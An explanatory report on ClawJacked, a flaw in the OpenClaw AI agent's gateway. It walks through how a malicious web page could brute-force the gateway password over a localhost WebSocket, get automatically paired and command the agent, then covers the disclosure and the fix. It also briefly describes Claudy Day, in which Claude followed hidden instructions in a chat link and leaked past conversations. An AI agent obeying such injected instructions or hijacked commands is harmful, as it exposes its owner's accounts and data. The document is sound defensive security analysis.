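# ClawJacked: the flaw that let websites take over the OpenClaw AI agent

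## OpenClaw, its gateway, and how a web page can reach a program on your own computer

ClawJacked is a security flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to act for a person, for example by sending messages or running commands. Oasis Security published the flaw on 26 February 2026, and OpenClaw's maintainers have since fixed it. The flaw involved the gateway, the OpenClaw program that checks who is connecting, keeps the settings and directs the agent. Before the fix, if someone opened a malicious web page while OpenClaw was running, code in the page could guess the gateway's password and then give the agent orders.

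The flaw comes partly from how OpenClaw's developers built the gateway and partly from a property of web browsers that is much older than OpenClaw.

### The project

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay, as a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. Most accounts say he renamed it twice in the last week of January 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had raised a trademark complaint about the name Clawdbot. OpenClaw's page of project lore says the name changed to Moltbot on 27 January and to OpenClaw on 30 January. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found six names in the revision history of the project's front page: Warelay, CLAWDIS, CLAWDBOT, Clawdbot, Moltbot and OpenClaw. Anyone searching for early reports about the software has to try several of them.

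OpenClaw became popular very quickly. It had 247,000 stars on GitHub, where its developers keep the code, by 2 March 2026, and 359,370 on 17 April. A star is a bookmark that also signals approval. Starring a project does not install it, so these figures measure attention and are a poor guide to how many computers had the flaw.

In mid-February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. He wrote that he wanted to build an agent "that even my mum can use", and that this would need much more thought about safety. Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as promising that OpenClaw would continue in a foundation with OpenAI's ongoing support. Oasis Security published ClawJacked less than two weeks later.

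The foundation was not announced until July 2026, according to the software company Red Hat, a founding member. It is an American non-profit with OpenAI among its major donors, and Steinberger still makes the technical decisions, according to OpenClaw's *Introducing the OpenClaw Foundation* (2026). The same announcement introduces the project's first full-time team, so in February a program with hundreds of thousands of admirers had no full-time staff to deal with a report like the one from Oasis.

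Version 2.0 followed on 30 August 2026. Its formal number is 2026.8.1, since OpenClaw's version numbers begin with the year and month. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports contributions from 933 developers and more than 16,000 pull requests (proposed code changes). According to the OpenClaw team's *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (2026), those pull requests were roughly half of all the ones the project had ever merged. Before 2.0, the team had shipped 106 releases in 230 days, so a copy that hadn't been updated for a month could easily be a dozen versions behind. The latest stable version in Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026), which runs to 11 November, is 2026.11.3, released on 10 November.

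### The gateway and what connects to it

Users mostly talk to OpenClaw through chat services they already use, while its gateway runs in the background, normally with one gateway per computer. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, the gateway holds the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal and iMessage. It also accepts connections from control programs, such as the Mac app, the command-line tool and the page for managing OpenClaw in a browser.

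Phones, computers and apps can also connect to the gateway as nodes, which can carry out commands for it. Each node declares which commands it offers when it connects. The developers list commands for taking pictures, recording the screen and reporting the device's location.

Control programs and nodes both reach the gateway over a WebSocket, a connection between a web page or program and a server that stays open in both directions. Either side can send a message at any time, whereas on an ordinary web connection the server only responds to the browser's requests. This suits the gateway, which has to be able to pass a command to a phone at any moment.

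To see how the parts work together, suppose a woman has left an old phone by her front door and connected it as a node. From work, she messages her agent on Telegram to ask whether a parcel has come.

1. The message reaches the gateway over its connection to Telegram. The gateway checks the sender. By default it holds off people it does not know until the owner approves them, according to OpenClaw's README file.
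2. The gateway passes the message into a session, which is a running conversation with a stored history. OpenClaw then puts together a prompt from the message, the earlier conversation and a description of the available tools, and gives it to the language model. Often that model runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI.
3. The model returns a request to use the phone's camera. The gateway sends the command to the phone over the WebSocket that the phone keeps open.
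4. The phone takes the picture and sends it back. The model looks at it and writes an answer, and the gateway posts the answer on Telegram.

The phone takes the picture because the command came from its gateway. It cannot independently check who wrote the message on Telegram. In *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the gateway "a key trust boundary" for a similar reason, since channel access, routing and the link between a message and a session all depend on it. They also single out the tools, where a bad instruction turns into a real action on files, services or devices.

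A control program doesn't need to go through Telegram. Once the gateway has accepted it with full rights, it can start a task for the agent, send a message through one of the owner's accounts, or read past conversations. What an intruder could do with this access depends on what the owner has connected. In the OpenClaw team's example for version 2.0, the owner's brother asks by iMessage which iPad the owner bought for their father, and the agent finds the receipt in the owner's email and sends him the answer. An intruder who controlled that agent could read the owner's mail and write to the family under the owner's name. OpenClaw's developers also warn that in the main session, the agent's tools run directly on the owner's computer unless the owner has set up a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a program can access.

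Someone who controls the gateway does not need to break into the owner's mail account or phone separately, because the owner has already given the agent access to them.

### Login and pairing

A new device normally has to get past two checks, and ClawJacked is easier to follow if one keeps them apart.

The first message on a new connection must be a request to connect, and in the usual set-up it carries a secret that the gateway compares with its own. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol auth*, the owner can set the gateway to use either a token, which is a long random string, or a password. The gateway checks both in the same way, but a token is far harder to guess than a password that a person chose. At, say, a hundred guesses a second, a script gets through a list of 10,000 common passwords in under two minutes. A random 128-bit token has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so finding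 it at the same speed would take around 5 × 10^28 years on average. A server can protect even a weak password with a rate limit, which caps the number of failed logins it allows in a given time.

The second check is pairing, in which the gateway accepts a new device as trusted. Each device is identified by a pair of cryptographic keys. When a device connects, the gateway sends it a fresh random value, and the device signs that value with its private key to prove that it holds the key and is not replaying an old message. If the device is new, someone has to approve it. The gateway then issues the device its own token for later connections, limited to the role and rights that were approved. For example, a device with limited rights cannot use its token to manage other people's devices.

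Pairing is meant to protect the gateway if its password leaks. A stranger with the password still connects as an unknown device, which the owner can refuse. This works only if the owner is asked to approve the device.

### Why the gateway trusted its own computer

Every computer has an address for reaching programs running on itself, usually 127.0.0.1, commonly called localhost or loopback. Traffic to this address never leaves the machine, so if a program listens only on localhost, other computers cannot connect to it directly, even from the same Wi-Fi network.

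By default, the gateway listens only on localhost, which OpenClaw's *Network* calls "loopback first". An owner who wants it to listen on other addresses must set up a valid form of login. For access from elsewhere, the developers recommend leaving the gateway on localhost and using an encrypted tunnel or a private network such as Tailscale. Localhost is a sensible default because people constantly scan the internet for open services, and a gateway on localhost does not show up in those scans.

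The developers also let the gateway automatically approve pairing for connections from localhost. Their stated reason is "to keep same-host UX smooth", where UX means user experience. Otherwise, someone who has just installed OpenClaw and opens its app on the same machine would have to approve their own computer before doing anything. Before ClawJacked was fixed, the rule also covered connections through the gateway computer's own address on a Tailscale network, according to a copy of OpenClaw's documentation from that period. By the summer of 2026, the developers required explicit approval for connections through that address but still allowed automatic approval on localhost.

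The rule has a reasonable justification besides convenience. A program that can connect from localhost is already running on the owner's computer. If it is malicious and runs under the owner's account, it can probably read the owner's files anyway, perhaps including the one that holds the gateway's secret, so requiring another approval would add little protection. OpenClaw's own client programs also treat localhost as trusted. When a login fails because of a mismatched token, they may retry with a saved device token, but only if the gateway is on localhost or they can verify its certificate against a stored fingerprint.

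Automatic approval did not remove the login. According to the current documentation, the gateway's login applies to all connections, local or remote. In the older copy, the gateway closes the connection if the owner has set a token and the client sends the wrong one. But with automatic approval, a correct password could be enough to connect a new device on localhost, while a new device on another computer also needed the owner's approval.

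The web browser is another weakness in the argument for trusting localhost. A browser runs on the owner's computer, so its connections to the gateway come from localhost like those of any other local program. But it also runs code from the websites the owner visits. That code cannot read the owner's files, though it can use the browser to open connections.

### What a browser lets a web page do

Browsers have dealt with untrusted code since the 1990s, and their main defence is the same-origin policy, which limits what code from one origin can read from another. An origin is the combination of a scheme (such as http or https), a host name and a port, the number that distinguishes one service on a computer from another. Two pages share an origin only if all three match, so a page on a gossip site cannot read the messages in a mail account open in the next tab.

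The same-origin policy restricts reading replies much more than sending requests. Suppose a page from https://news.example is open on a computer whose gateway listens at the default address, http://127.0.0.1:18789. The two origins differ in scheme, host and port, but code in the page can still make the browser send a simple request to the gateway. The request arrives because the browser is running on the same computer. The browser then withholds the reply from the page unless the server has explicitly allowed that site to read it. For more unusual kinds of request, the browser checks that the server allows them before sending them.

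To guess the gateway's password, a web page needs to read the gateway's replies. Without them, it cannot easily tell whether a guess was right, and even after a right guess it could not exchange messages with the gateway. If the gateway had accepted only ordinary web requests, the same-origin policy would have been a serious obstacle.

WebSocket connections fall outside this protection. Under RFC 6455, *The WebSocket Protocol* (Ian Fette and Alexey Melnikov, Internet Engineering Task Force, 2011), a connection begins with an ordinary web request in which the browser asks the server to switch to WebSocket. The browser includes a random key, and the server has to return a value that it computes from that key with a fixed formula. This prevents a page from opening a WebSocket to a program that doesn't support the protocol, such as a mail server, but it doesn't protect the gateway, which does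 support it.

Once the server has agreed, the page can send messages and read everything that comes back, whatever the two origins are. The standard deliberately leaves the server to choose which sites to accept, because a site may have good reasons to take live prices or chat messages from another company's server. Browser makers have recently begun to restrict connections from public websites to programs on the visitor's own machine, but the standard does not require this.

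To help the server decide whether to accept the connection, the browser's opening request includes an Origin header, which identifies the origin the page came from. The page's code cannot change this header. A server performs an origin check by comparing the header with a list of sites it expects. Fette and Melnikov recommend that servers meant only for certain sites perform this check and refuse the connection if the origin is wrong. They do not require the check, but they warn that a server without one will accept connections from anywhere.

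In the example above, the header would read https://news.example, while the gateway's own control page would send a different value. The gateway could therefore have used the header to tell the two apart at the start of every browser connection, before checking any password. The network address would not have helped, because both connections come from 127.0.0.1.

An origin check also has limits, because it relies on browsers to fill in the header accurately. Any other program can put anything in the header or leave it out, so the check doesn't stop malicious software already on the machine, and a server still needs a login. The check is also slightly awkward for a program like the gateway, which serves command-line tools and phones as well as browsers. Many of these other clients have no web origin to report, so requiring one for every connection would lock them out. The gateway's developers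 therefore had to decide which connections to check, and any browser connection their rule misses goes unchecked.

OpenClaw's developers were still fixing the gateway's origin checks after ClawJacked. The release notes for a March 2026 version, *npm openclaw 2026.3.11*, describe a change that makes the gateway validate the origin of every browser connection. Before that, connections through a trusted proxy, an intermediate server that authenticates the user, could bypass the check, and an untrusted website could gain administrator rights that way.

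## What Oasis Security tested and reported

Researchers at Oasis Security, a company that sells software for controlling what AI agents can access, found that the gateway did not check the origin of some browser connections and that two of its other protections did not apply on localhost. Elad Luz, the company's research lead, described the flaw in a blog post, *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026), and a longer technical paper, *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* (2026), both dated 26 February 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), Oasis came up with the name ClawJacked, though Luz does not use it in either document.

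### The assumed situation and the stages of the attack

Luz describes a developer who runs OpenClaw on a laptop. The gateway listens only on localhost, and the developer has protected it with a password. The developer then visits a malicious website, or a legitimate one that an attacker has hacked. Oasis says the attack needs no user interaction, which is true once the page is open.

The developer's choice of a password matters because Luz reports no successful attack on a token. In GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), OpenClaw's maintainers list a guessable password as one of four conditions for the attack.

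In Luz's post, the attack has five stages:

1. The victim opens the website in an ordinary browser.
2. Code in the page opens a WebSocket to the gateway on the same computer, and the browser allows it.
3. The code tries one password after another, at hundreds of guesses per second.
4. Once a password works, the code registers as a trusted device. The gateway approves the pairing without asking the owner.
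5. The attacker can then give the agent orders, read the gateway's settings and logs, and list the connected devices.

In the longer paper, Luz traces this to three weaknesses and writes that none of them would have been enough alone.

One flaw was the gap in the origin check. The gateway checked the origin of connections from certain browser-based clients but not from others, such as command-line tools and phone apps. It relied on each client to report its own type, so code in a web page could claim to be an exempt type. The browser still sent the malicious site's real origin, but the gateway ignored it.

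The gateway also had a rate limit of ten attempts in 60 seconds, with a five-minute lockout for anyone who exceeded it. But the limit exempted localhost completely, and the gateway did not count or log failed guesses from there.

Finally, the gateway automatically paired connections from localhost, including those from a browser, because it checked only the network address. Luz thinks the gateway's designers probably did not consider that a stranger's website could connect this way.

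A complete origin check would have blocked the page before it could guess any passwords. With a pairing prompt, an attacker who guessed the right password would still have needed the owner's approval. A rate limit would only have slowed the guessing, though by a very large factor.

### How fast the guessing went

The post reports "hundreds of password guesses per second", and the paper reports more than 300. Luz says his team sustained this rate in the lab using only code running in a browser. Each guess included a new connection, an answer to the gateway's random challenge and a cryptographic signature. The code could provide the signature because it could create a new device key for itself.

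The table compares the times in the paper with what they would have been if the gateway's ordinary limit had applied to localhost. The last column is a calculation that assumes the attacker makes exactly ten guesses a minute to avoid the lockout.

| Passwords to try | Time reported by Luz | Time at ten guesses a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 100 common passwords | under 1 second | 10 minutes |
| 10,000 | about 30 seconds | about 17 hours |
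| 100,000 | about 5 minutes | about 7 days |

The times Luz reports fit his rate of just over 300 guesses per second. They matter because the code in the page generally runs only while the page is open. Someone who closes a suspicious page after two seconds has already given it time to try the 100 most common passwords. Trying 100,000 takes several minutes, and people often leave a tab open that long. Under the ordinary limit it would have taken about a week, and very few people would keep the same page open for that long. The limit would therefore have protected most passwords, but a very common one could still have been guessed if the page was left open during a coffee break.

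The measurements support the claim that a password in a list of 100,000 would be guessed within minutes. Luz's broader conclusion, that a human-chosen password "doesn't stand a chance", is too strong. At 300 guesses per second, it would take about 22 years to try all of the roughly 209 billion possible passwords of eight lowercase letters. People rarely choose eight letters at random, but some use password managers, which can generate random passwords for them.

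The test does not show how often the attack would work against real owners. Luz does not say what password his team set on the test gateway, how far down the list it was, or how many OpenClaw owners use a password from such a list.

### What the demonstration reached

Luz reports that his team ran the whole attack. From a page on an unrelated website, their proof of concept (a working demonstration that a flaw can be used) guessed the password, connected with full permissions and exchanged messages with the agent, all without any sign to the user. This is the strongest evidence in either account because it shows that the weaknesses worked together in a real browser against a running gateway. Luz does not name the browser, but he writes in the paper that Chrome, Edge and most configurations of Firefox allowed this kind of connection at the time, while Safari blocked it from pages served over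 https.

The gateway gave the attacker's code administrator rights, and Luz lists what those rights covered. An administrator could:

- read past conversations with the agent
- change the gateway's settings
- approve other devices
- send messages through the owner's connected accounts
- schedule tasks for the agent to carry out later.

Scheduled tasks are a particular worry because they could keep running after the victim closed the page. Luz lists the available functions and their security implications but does not report trying each one.

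The paper also includes two limits that Luz left out of the blog post. First, the gateway blanked out secrets such as passwords and keys when it sent its settings to a client, so the attacker would see which services the owner used but not the keys to them. Second, a command sent to a connected phone or computer was still subject to that device's security policy. It is unclear how much protection the second limit gave, because the paper also says an attacker could change the rules by which connected devices approve commands. Luz does not report trying to bypass a device's policy this way.

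Luz writes in the post that an attacker could tell the agent to search the developer's Slack history for keys, read private messages, copy files from connected devices or run commands on them. For a developer with typical connections, he calls this "equivalent to full workstation compromise".

Here Luz is reasoning from the access his team gained and does not describe carrying out these actions. In a later article for Security Magazine, *What Claude and OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Reveal About AI Agents* (2026), he writes that the team demonstrated the attack in a "bare-bones" configuration and that the danger grows the more the agent can reach. Çıtak (2026), in *ClawJacked flaw lets malicious sites hijack OpenClaw, steal data*, mentions an Oasis video that shows data theft, but Luz does not say in his written accounts what data, if any, his team took.

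The inference is still reasonable. The agent has no obvious way to tell an intruder with administrator rights from its owner, so if the owner can ask it to search Slack or run a command, an intruder probably can too. The model might refuse some requests or get them wrong, and Luz gives no success rate for harmful tasks. But "full workstation compromise" seems a fair description of the risk to a developer who gave the agent wide access and no sandbox. It fits much less well for someone who connected one chat account and kept the tools in a sandbox.

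The accounts differ most on stolen credentials. In the Security Magazine article, Luz writes that a compromised OpenClaw "can dump credentials". If he means the gateway's settings, that is hard to reconcile with the blanked-out secrets in his own paper. An attacker might still get credentials by asking the agent to look for them in files or messages, if the agent can read those and carries out the request.

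### What the test could not show

This was a laboratory test by one company. OpenClaw's maintainers accepted the report and thanked Luz in their advisory, which is good reason to believe the weaknesses were real. The advisory includes no separate measurement of the guessing speed and no test of what a hijacked agent would do.

The press coverage adds little independent evidence. Digital IT News' *Oasis Security Uncovers Critical OpenClaw Vulnerability* repeats much of the blog post almost word for word. CPO Magazine's *Security Research Finds OpenClaw AI Agent “Trivially Vulnerable” to Hijacking* cites Diana Kelley of Noma Security, who blames "misplaced trust in local connections", and Mark McClain of SailPoint, who calls the incident a preview of what is to come. Both work for security companies, and neither says they repeated the test.

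Luz also does not say how many users were vulnerable. He writes that thousands of developers use OpenClaw and gives its number of GitHub stars, but not the number of people running an affected version with a guessable password. He reports no attack on a real user, but this is only weak evidence that none took place, since the gateway did not log failed password guesses from localhost.

Oasis sent the maintainers the technical details and its proof-of-concept code, and they produced a fix in less than 24 hours. According to The Hacker News, the fixed version came out on 26 February, the same day Luz published. Owners therefore had very little time to update before attackers could read how the flaw worked.

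### Oasis's commercial interest and Luz's later articles

Luz ends both February accounts with general advice to organisations and a recommendation for an Oasis product, Agentic Access Management. The product is meant to give an agent only the access it needs for a task and withdraw it afterwards. In the paper, Luz writes that it would limit the damage from a hijacked agent in a case like this one. He reports no test of the product against the attack.

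Three weeks later, on 19 March 2026, Oasis Security (2026) announced $120 million in new investment, bringing its total funding to $195 million. The announcement does not mention OpenClaw, but its sales pitch is close to the one in Luz's accounts, that companies are taking on risks they cannot see when they give agents access to their systems. Oasis benefits when companies worry about these risks.

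That interest is a reason to be careful with phrases like "full workstation compromise", and with the inference from one flaw in one program to a general need for the kind of product Oasis sells. It gives little reason to doubt the guessing speed, which other researchers could check against an old copy of OpenClaw.

Luz makes that step most clearly in his later articles. In Security Magazine, he discusses ClawJacked together with Claudy Day, a set of flaws Oasis found in Anthropic's assistant Claude. In that attack, a search ad led the user to a chat link with hidden instructions, and Claude followed them and sent information from the user's past conversations to the attacker. Luz argues that in both cases "a single manipulated input" was enough to compromise everything the agent could reach.

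The comparison fits the damage well but the cause poorly. The attacker in Claudy Day tricked the language model, while the attacker in ClawJacked guessed a password to get in before the model was involved. A program with no AI in it could have had the same flaw. Luz also writes that the attacks were "preventable, not at the vulnerability level, but at the governance level", by which he means controls on what agents may access and do. This seems wrong for ClawJacked, since the maintainers fixed the flaw by changing the gateway's code. Tighter controls on the agent are also worth having, because they would have reduced what an intruder could get from it.

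Luz returned to the subject on 8 June 2026 in a TechRadar opinion article, *What the OpenClaw vulnerability reveals about the future of agentic AI security*. He reports no new test. He describes AI agents as "operational actors rather than simple productivity tools" and repeats that taking over one agent "could effectively compromise an entire workstation". He argues that companies are unprepared, citing a Deloitte finding that 74% of companies plan to deploy agents within two years while only 21% have a mature system for governing them. These figures cover agents in general and do not measure how many people had the OpenClaw flaw.

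His more persuasive argument in June is about what he calls shadow AI, agents that employees install without telling their IT department. A developer can easily install OpenClaw on a work laptop. A company that hasn't been told would not know it had a vulnerable gateway to update, however quickly the maintainers had released the fix.

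## What the maintainers' advisory and repair show

OpenClaw's maintainers described the flaw, the affected versions and the repair in a public advisory, GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4. In the GitHub Advisory Database's copy, they confirm the three weaknesses that Luz described but describe the danger in milder terms. Luz had called OpenClaw "trivially vulnerable" to hijacking from any website the developer visits. The maintainers call the flaw "serious, but conditional" and stress that it did not by itself let a stranger on the internet run code on the owner's computer without logging in.

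The maintainers also call the flaw a "hardening gap". Hardening usually means adding protection to something that already works as intended, so the term understates the problem with the origin check, which the gateway already had but skipped for some clients. "Conditional" is fairer, because the attack as published required a guessable password.

### Three causes and their repairs

Peter Steinberger (2026) made the repair in *fix(gateway): harden browser websocket auth chain*, which changed seven files, adding 105 lines and deleting seven. About two-thirds of the added lines are tests, so the change to the gateway itself was small.

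| Before the repair | From version 2026.2.25 |
|---|---|
| The gateway checked the origin of its own control page and web chat, but not of some other types of client. | The gateway checks the origin of any client that connects directly from a browser. |
| Failed logins from localhost did not count towards a rate limit. | Failed logins from a browser count, including those from localhost. |
| The gateway silently paired new devices on localhost, even when they connected through a browser. | A new browser client needs the owner's approval, unless it is the control page or web chat. |

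The most instructive of the three changes is that the gateway now decides whether to check a client's origin by looking for the Origin header, instead of relying on how the client identifies itself. A web page cannot remove that header, so it can no longer avoid the check by falsely identifying itself as another type of client.

Steinberger exempted connections that arrive through a trusted proxy. According to the advisory, he did this to keep existing set-ups working. OSV's *GHSA-5wcw-8jjv-m286* (2026) records that the exemption was itself a weakness.

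Steinberger added a second rate limiter that handles only browser connections. It runs even if the owner has never configured a rate limit, and it never exempts localhost. The advisory describes password guessing, but the limiter also counts wrong tokens.

The repair to pairing still lets the control page and web chat pair without a prompt on the same computer, which keeps most of the convenience of automatic approval. This exception seems reasonable because the gateway was already checking the origin of both. A stranger's website that claimed to be the control page would fail that check before it reached pairing.

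GitLab's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026) lists the flaw under three standard classes of weakness, which match the three causes fairly well. "Origin validation error" refers to the skipped origin check, and "improper restriction of excessive authentication attempts" refers to the missing rate limit. "Improper authentication" is much broader but presumably covers the silent pairing.

### What each repair does without the others

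The gateway checks a browser connection's origin first, then its password or token, and finally whether the device is paired. Any one of the repairs would have hindered the attacker, but some would have helped much more than others. The tests that OpenClaw added with the repair make this fairly easy to see, because each covers a different protection.

In the origin test, a simulated page from an attacker's website tries to connect while posing as an ordinary client program. The test passes only if the gateway refuses the connection because of its origin. This protection doesn't depend on the strength of the owner's password.

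The rate-limit test uses a page from the gateway's own address, so the origin check lets it through. The test sets the limit to one failure and leaves the general exemption for localhost on. To pass, the gateway must respond to the first wrong guess with a message to try again later. Rate limiting alone would still have allowed an attacker a few guesses, which is enough against the very weakest passwords.

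In the pairing test, which goes furthest, the simulated page again passes the origin check but also presents the correct secret and asks for administrator rights. To pass, the gateway must refuse the connection and leave a pairing request for the owner. This protects owners well if they read the request, but some people approve whatever appears on their screen.

The best reason to add the other two measures to an effective origin check is that such checks can have gaps, as this one did. In the configuration guide, Steinberger describes the new rate limit as "defense-in-depth", meaning a further layer in case another fails. The proxy problem became known only two weeks after the repair, which suggests that he was right not to rely on the origin check alone.

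The people who made the repair wrote these tests, which use simulated connections. The tests are good evidence that the gateway now behaves as the advisory describes in the cases tested. The advisory doesn't mention anyone running Oasis's proof of concept against the repaired version, which would have been a useful extra check.

### The four conditions

The maintainers list four conditions in the advisory, all of which had to hold for the attack to succeed:

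1. The gateway was reachable on localhost.
2. The owner had set it to use a password.
3. The owner opened a web page that the attacker controlled.
4. The attacker could guess the password in a feasible number of attempts.

The first was true of almost everyone who browsed the web on the computer that ran OpenClaw, since localhost was the default. It was less likely to be true of someone who kept the gateway on a spare machine. If they browsed on a different computer with no tunnel to the spare one, the malicious page would have had no gateway to connect to.

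The third condition is not much of an obstacle either, since an owner cannot sensibly avoid every malicious or hacked page.

The other two conditions both concern the password, and owners' passwords differed far more than their browsing did. An owner who used a long random token was safe from this attack even with all three weaknesses present, while one with a common password had almost no protection. Who was at risk therefore depended most on the type of login.

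The advisory doesn't discuss owners who had turned off the login. OpenClaw's *wizard cli reference*, in a copy from before the disclosure, advised this only for those who "fully trust every local process". A browser is a local process that routinely runs code from strangers, so hardly anyone following that advice should have turned the login off. Anyone who did had no password for an attacker to guess, but the second condition doesn't mean that they were safe.

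### The default was a token

According to a copy of OpenClaw's *Security* from around February 2026, the set-up program generated a token by default, "even for loopback", and the developers recommended tokens for most installations. The set-up guide for version 2026.3.2, released soon after the repair, describes the same default. If an owner forgot to set any secret, the gateway refused WebSocket connections.

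Luz writes that the flaw affected the bare gateway "running exactly as documented". This is true in that a password was a documented option and the owner needed no plugins or unusual settings to be vulnerable. But the default installation used a token, and Luz reports no successful attack against one, so a reader could easily misunderstand him to mean that the attack he demonstrated worked on the standard installation.

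Some owners had good reasons to choose a password. The *Security* page uses one in its example for people who put the gateway behind a reverse proxy, a server that receives outside connections and passes them on. A password is also easier than a token to remement and to type on a phone. The *Security* page also describes a command that checks an installation for common mistakes. Its summary of those checks mentions weak or short tokens but not weak passwords, so an owner who ran the command may have had no warning about a weak password.

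OpenClaw's *CLI Onboarding Reference* still recommends keeping token login enabled on localhost, so that programs on the same computer have to authenticate.

### A password and a token compared

Suppose Anna and Ben both run the vulnerable version on their laptops. Anna chose a password made of her dog's name and a year, while Ben kept the token from the set-up program.

Anna's password may not be on any list of common passwords, but it follows a common pattern. Pairing 1,000 popular pet names with each of 50 years gives 50,000 combinations. At 300 guesses per second, roughly the rate Luz reported, code in a web page could try them all in under three minutes.

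For Ben, take a token of 48 hexadecimal characters as an example. A hexadecimal character is one of 16 symbols, the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f, so each carries four bits of information and the whole token carries 192. The number of possible tokens is

16^48 = 2^192 ≈ 6.3 × 10^57.

Trying all of them at the same speed would take about 6.6 × 10^47 years. On average an attacker would find the token in half that time, which is still far longer than the age of the universe, about 1.4 × 10^10 years.

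If the gateway applies its documented rate limit to the page, a script guessing at full speed uses up its ten guesses almost at once and must wait out a five-minute lockout before the next ten. Trying N passwords takes about N/300 seconds without the limit and about 30N seconds with it, so the limit makes guessing roughly 9,000 times slower.

| Secret | Number of possibilities | Time to try all at 300 per second | Time to try all with the lockout |
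|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 100 most common passwords | 100 | under 1 second | about 45 minutes |
| Pet's name and a year | 50,000 | under 3 minutes | about 17 days |
| Four words picked at random from a list of 7,776 | 3.7 × 10^15 | about 390,000 years | about 3.5 billion years |
| Random token of 48 hexadecimal characters | 6.3 × 10^57 | about 6.6 × 10^47 years | about 6 × 10^51 years |

The lockout helps someone like Anna most. Ben doesn't need it, because his token was already too hard to guess.

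The four random words are there because password login was not inherently unsafe. If Anna had picked her words by rolling dice, the published attack would have failed against her even on the old version.

### How localhost came to be exempt

The rate limiter was probably about two weeks old when Oasis reported the flaw. The gateway seems to have had no general limit on failed logins until a contributor with the username buerbaumer proposed one. The resulting change, *feat(gateway): add auth rate-limiting & brute-force protection*, by buerbaumer and Steinberger, is the project's proposal number 15035. OpenClaw's notes for version 2026.2.13, a mid-February release, list proposals with numbers just below and just above it, which suggests that the limiter dates from around then.

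The rate limiter records the times of recent failed logins from each network address and discards any more than a minute old. It counts failures separately for different kinds of secret, so failures with a device's own token do not use up the allowance for the gateway's main password.

In their comments, buerbaumer and Steinberger explain that they exempted localhost so that local command-line sessions "are never locked out". They also wrote tests to make sure the exemption worked.

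The worry behind this was sensible, because all the programs on a computer share the address 127.0.0.1 and the limiter counted failures by address. If the owner changed the token but forgot to update a script that connected every few seconds, the script would fail ten times within a minute. The gateway would then lock out every local program, including the tool the owner needed to fix the problem.

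buerbaumer and Steinberger seem to have missed that a browser is also a local program. Owners can remove the exemption, and the documentation suggests doing so for test set-ups and strict proxy arrangements, but it doesn't mention web pages.

The maintainers' change also shows that, just before the repair, the limiter was still off unless the owner had configured it. Owners who had never touched the setting had no general limit on failed logins from any address. Luz's explanation, the exemption, therefore applies to the more careful owners, who had turned the limiter on and could reasonably have thought it protected them.

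The flaw existed before the exemption. The advisory covers every version up to 2026.2.24, including those from before the limiter existed. The developers could have closed the gap completely in mid-February, but they closed it only for connections from other computers.

The localhost exemption from rate limiting no longer applies to any connection that carries a browser's Origin header because, according to OpenClaw's *Rate limiting*, "a malicious page in a local browser is still an untrusted client". Owners cannot change this, but they can decide whether the ordinary limit applies to other local programs, which are exempt by default.

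The repair keeps the benefit of the original design, because an owner who mistypes the password ten times in the browser has to wait five minutes but can still use the command-line tool. Password guessing also now shows up in the log. According to the current documentation, repeated rate-limit entries there mean someone is guessing.

The developers have also become stricter with localhost elsewhere. The same page lists two limits that don't exempt it. One restricts failed logins at webhooks, the addresses where other services send the gateway automatic messages. The other caps how many connections can be open at once without having logged in.

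### From the report to the CVE number

The repair came quickly, while the public record took about three weeks to catch up.

- **25 February 2026:** Oasis probably reported the flaw on this day. Luz says the maintainers pushed a fix in less than 24 hours, and Steinberger's repair dates from early the next morning.
- **26 February:** Steinberger recorded the repair at 01:22 Central European Time. The maintainers released it in version 2026.2.25 later that day, and Oasis published its account.
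- **3 March:** The advisory appeared in GitHub's public database.
- **10 March:** VulnCheck, a security company that can issue CVE numbers, reserved one for the flaw, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026).
- **19 March:** VulnCheck published the flaw as CVE-2026-32025. A CVE number is the public identifier for one particular security flaw.

OpenClaw 2026.2.25 was released on 26 February, a day later than its version number suggests. In the advisory, the maintainers still give 2026.2.24 as the latest published version on that date. They had filled in the repaired version's number in advance and planned to publish the advisory as soon as the release was out.

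OpenClaw is open source, so publishing a repair also reveals what was broken. Steinberger's change included a release-notes entry describing the three repairs and the attack they were meant to prevent. Anyone following the code closely could have read it before the fixed version became available to install, less than a day later.

Ordinary owners had a harder time spotting the fix. OpenClaw's release notes for version 2026.2.25 contain 24 entries labelled as security fixes, and ClawJacked is the second. The maintainers thank Luz and explain the change accurately, but in a single dense sentence with no special warning. A reader who didn't already know about the flaw would have had little reason to think it more urgent than the surrounding entries, some of which concern emoji reactions in chat services.

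The later dates matter mainly to organisations that track flaws automatically. A scanner that used GitHub's database could have recognised a vulnerable copy from 3 March, five days after the release. One that relied on CVE numbers had no number to match until 19 March, when the US government's National Vulnerability Database also published its entry, *CVE-2026-32025 Detail*. A company that relied only on such a scanner could have had vulnerable copies of OpenClaw on its laptops and received no alert about this flaw for three weeks after Oasis publicly explained how the attack worked.

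## How serious the flaw was rated, and errors in the public record

Luz calls OpenClaw "trivially vulnerable" to hijacking, while the maintainers call the same flaw "serious, but conditional". These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because Luz's is about how little an attacker had to do and the maintainers' about what had to be true of the owner for the attack to work.

"Trivially" is a fair word from the attacker's side. An attacker can try the same malicious page on every visitor and loses nothing when an attempt fails. Suppose 10,000 OpenClaw owners open the page, one in ten of them uses a password, and one in five of those passwords is on the attacker's list. The attacker takes over 200 agents. These percentages are only illustrative, but an attacker could gain a lot even if the attack failed on 98% of owners.

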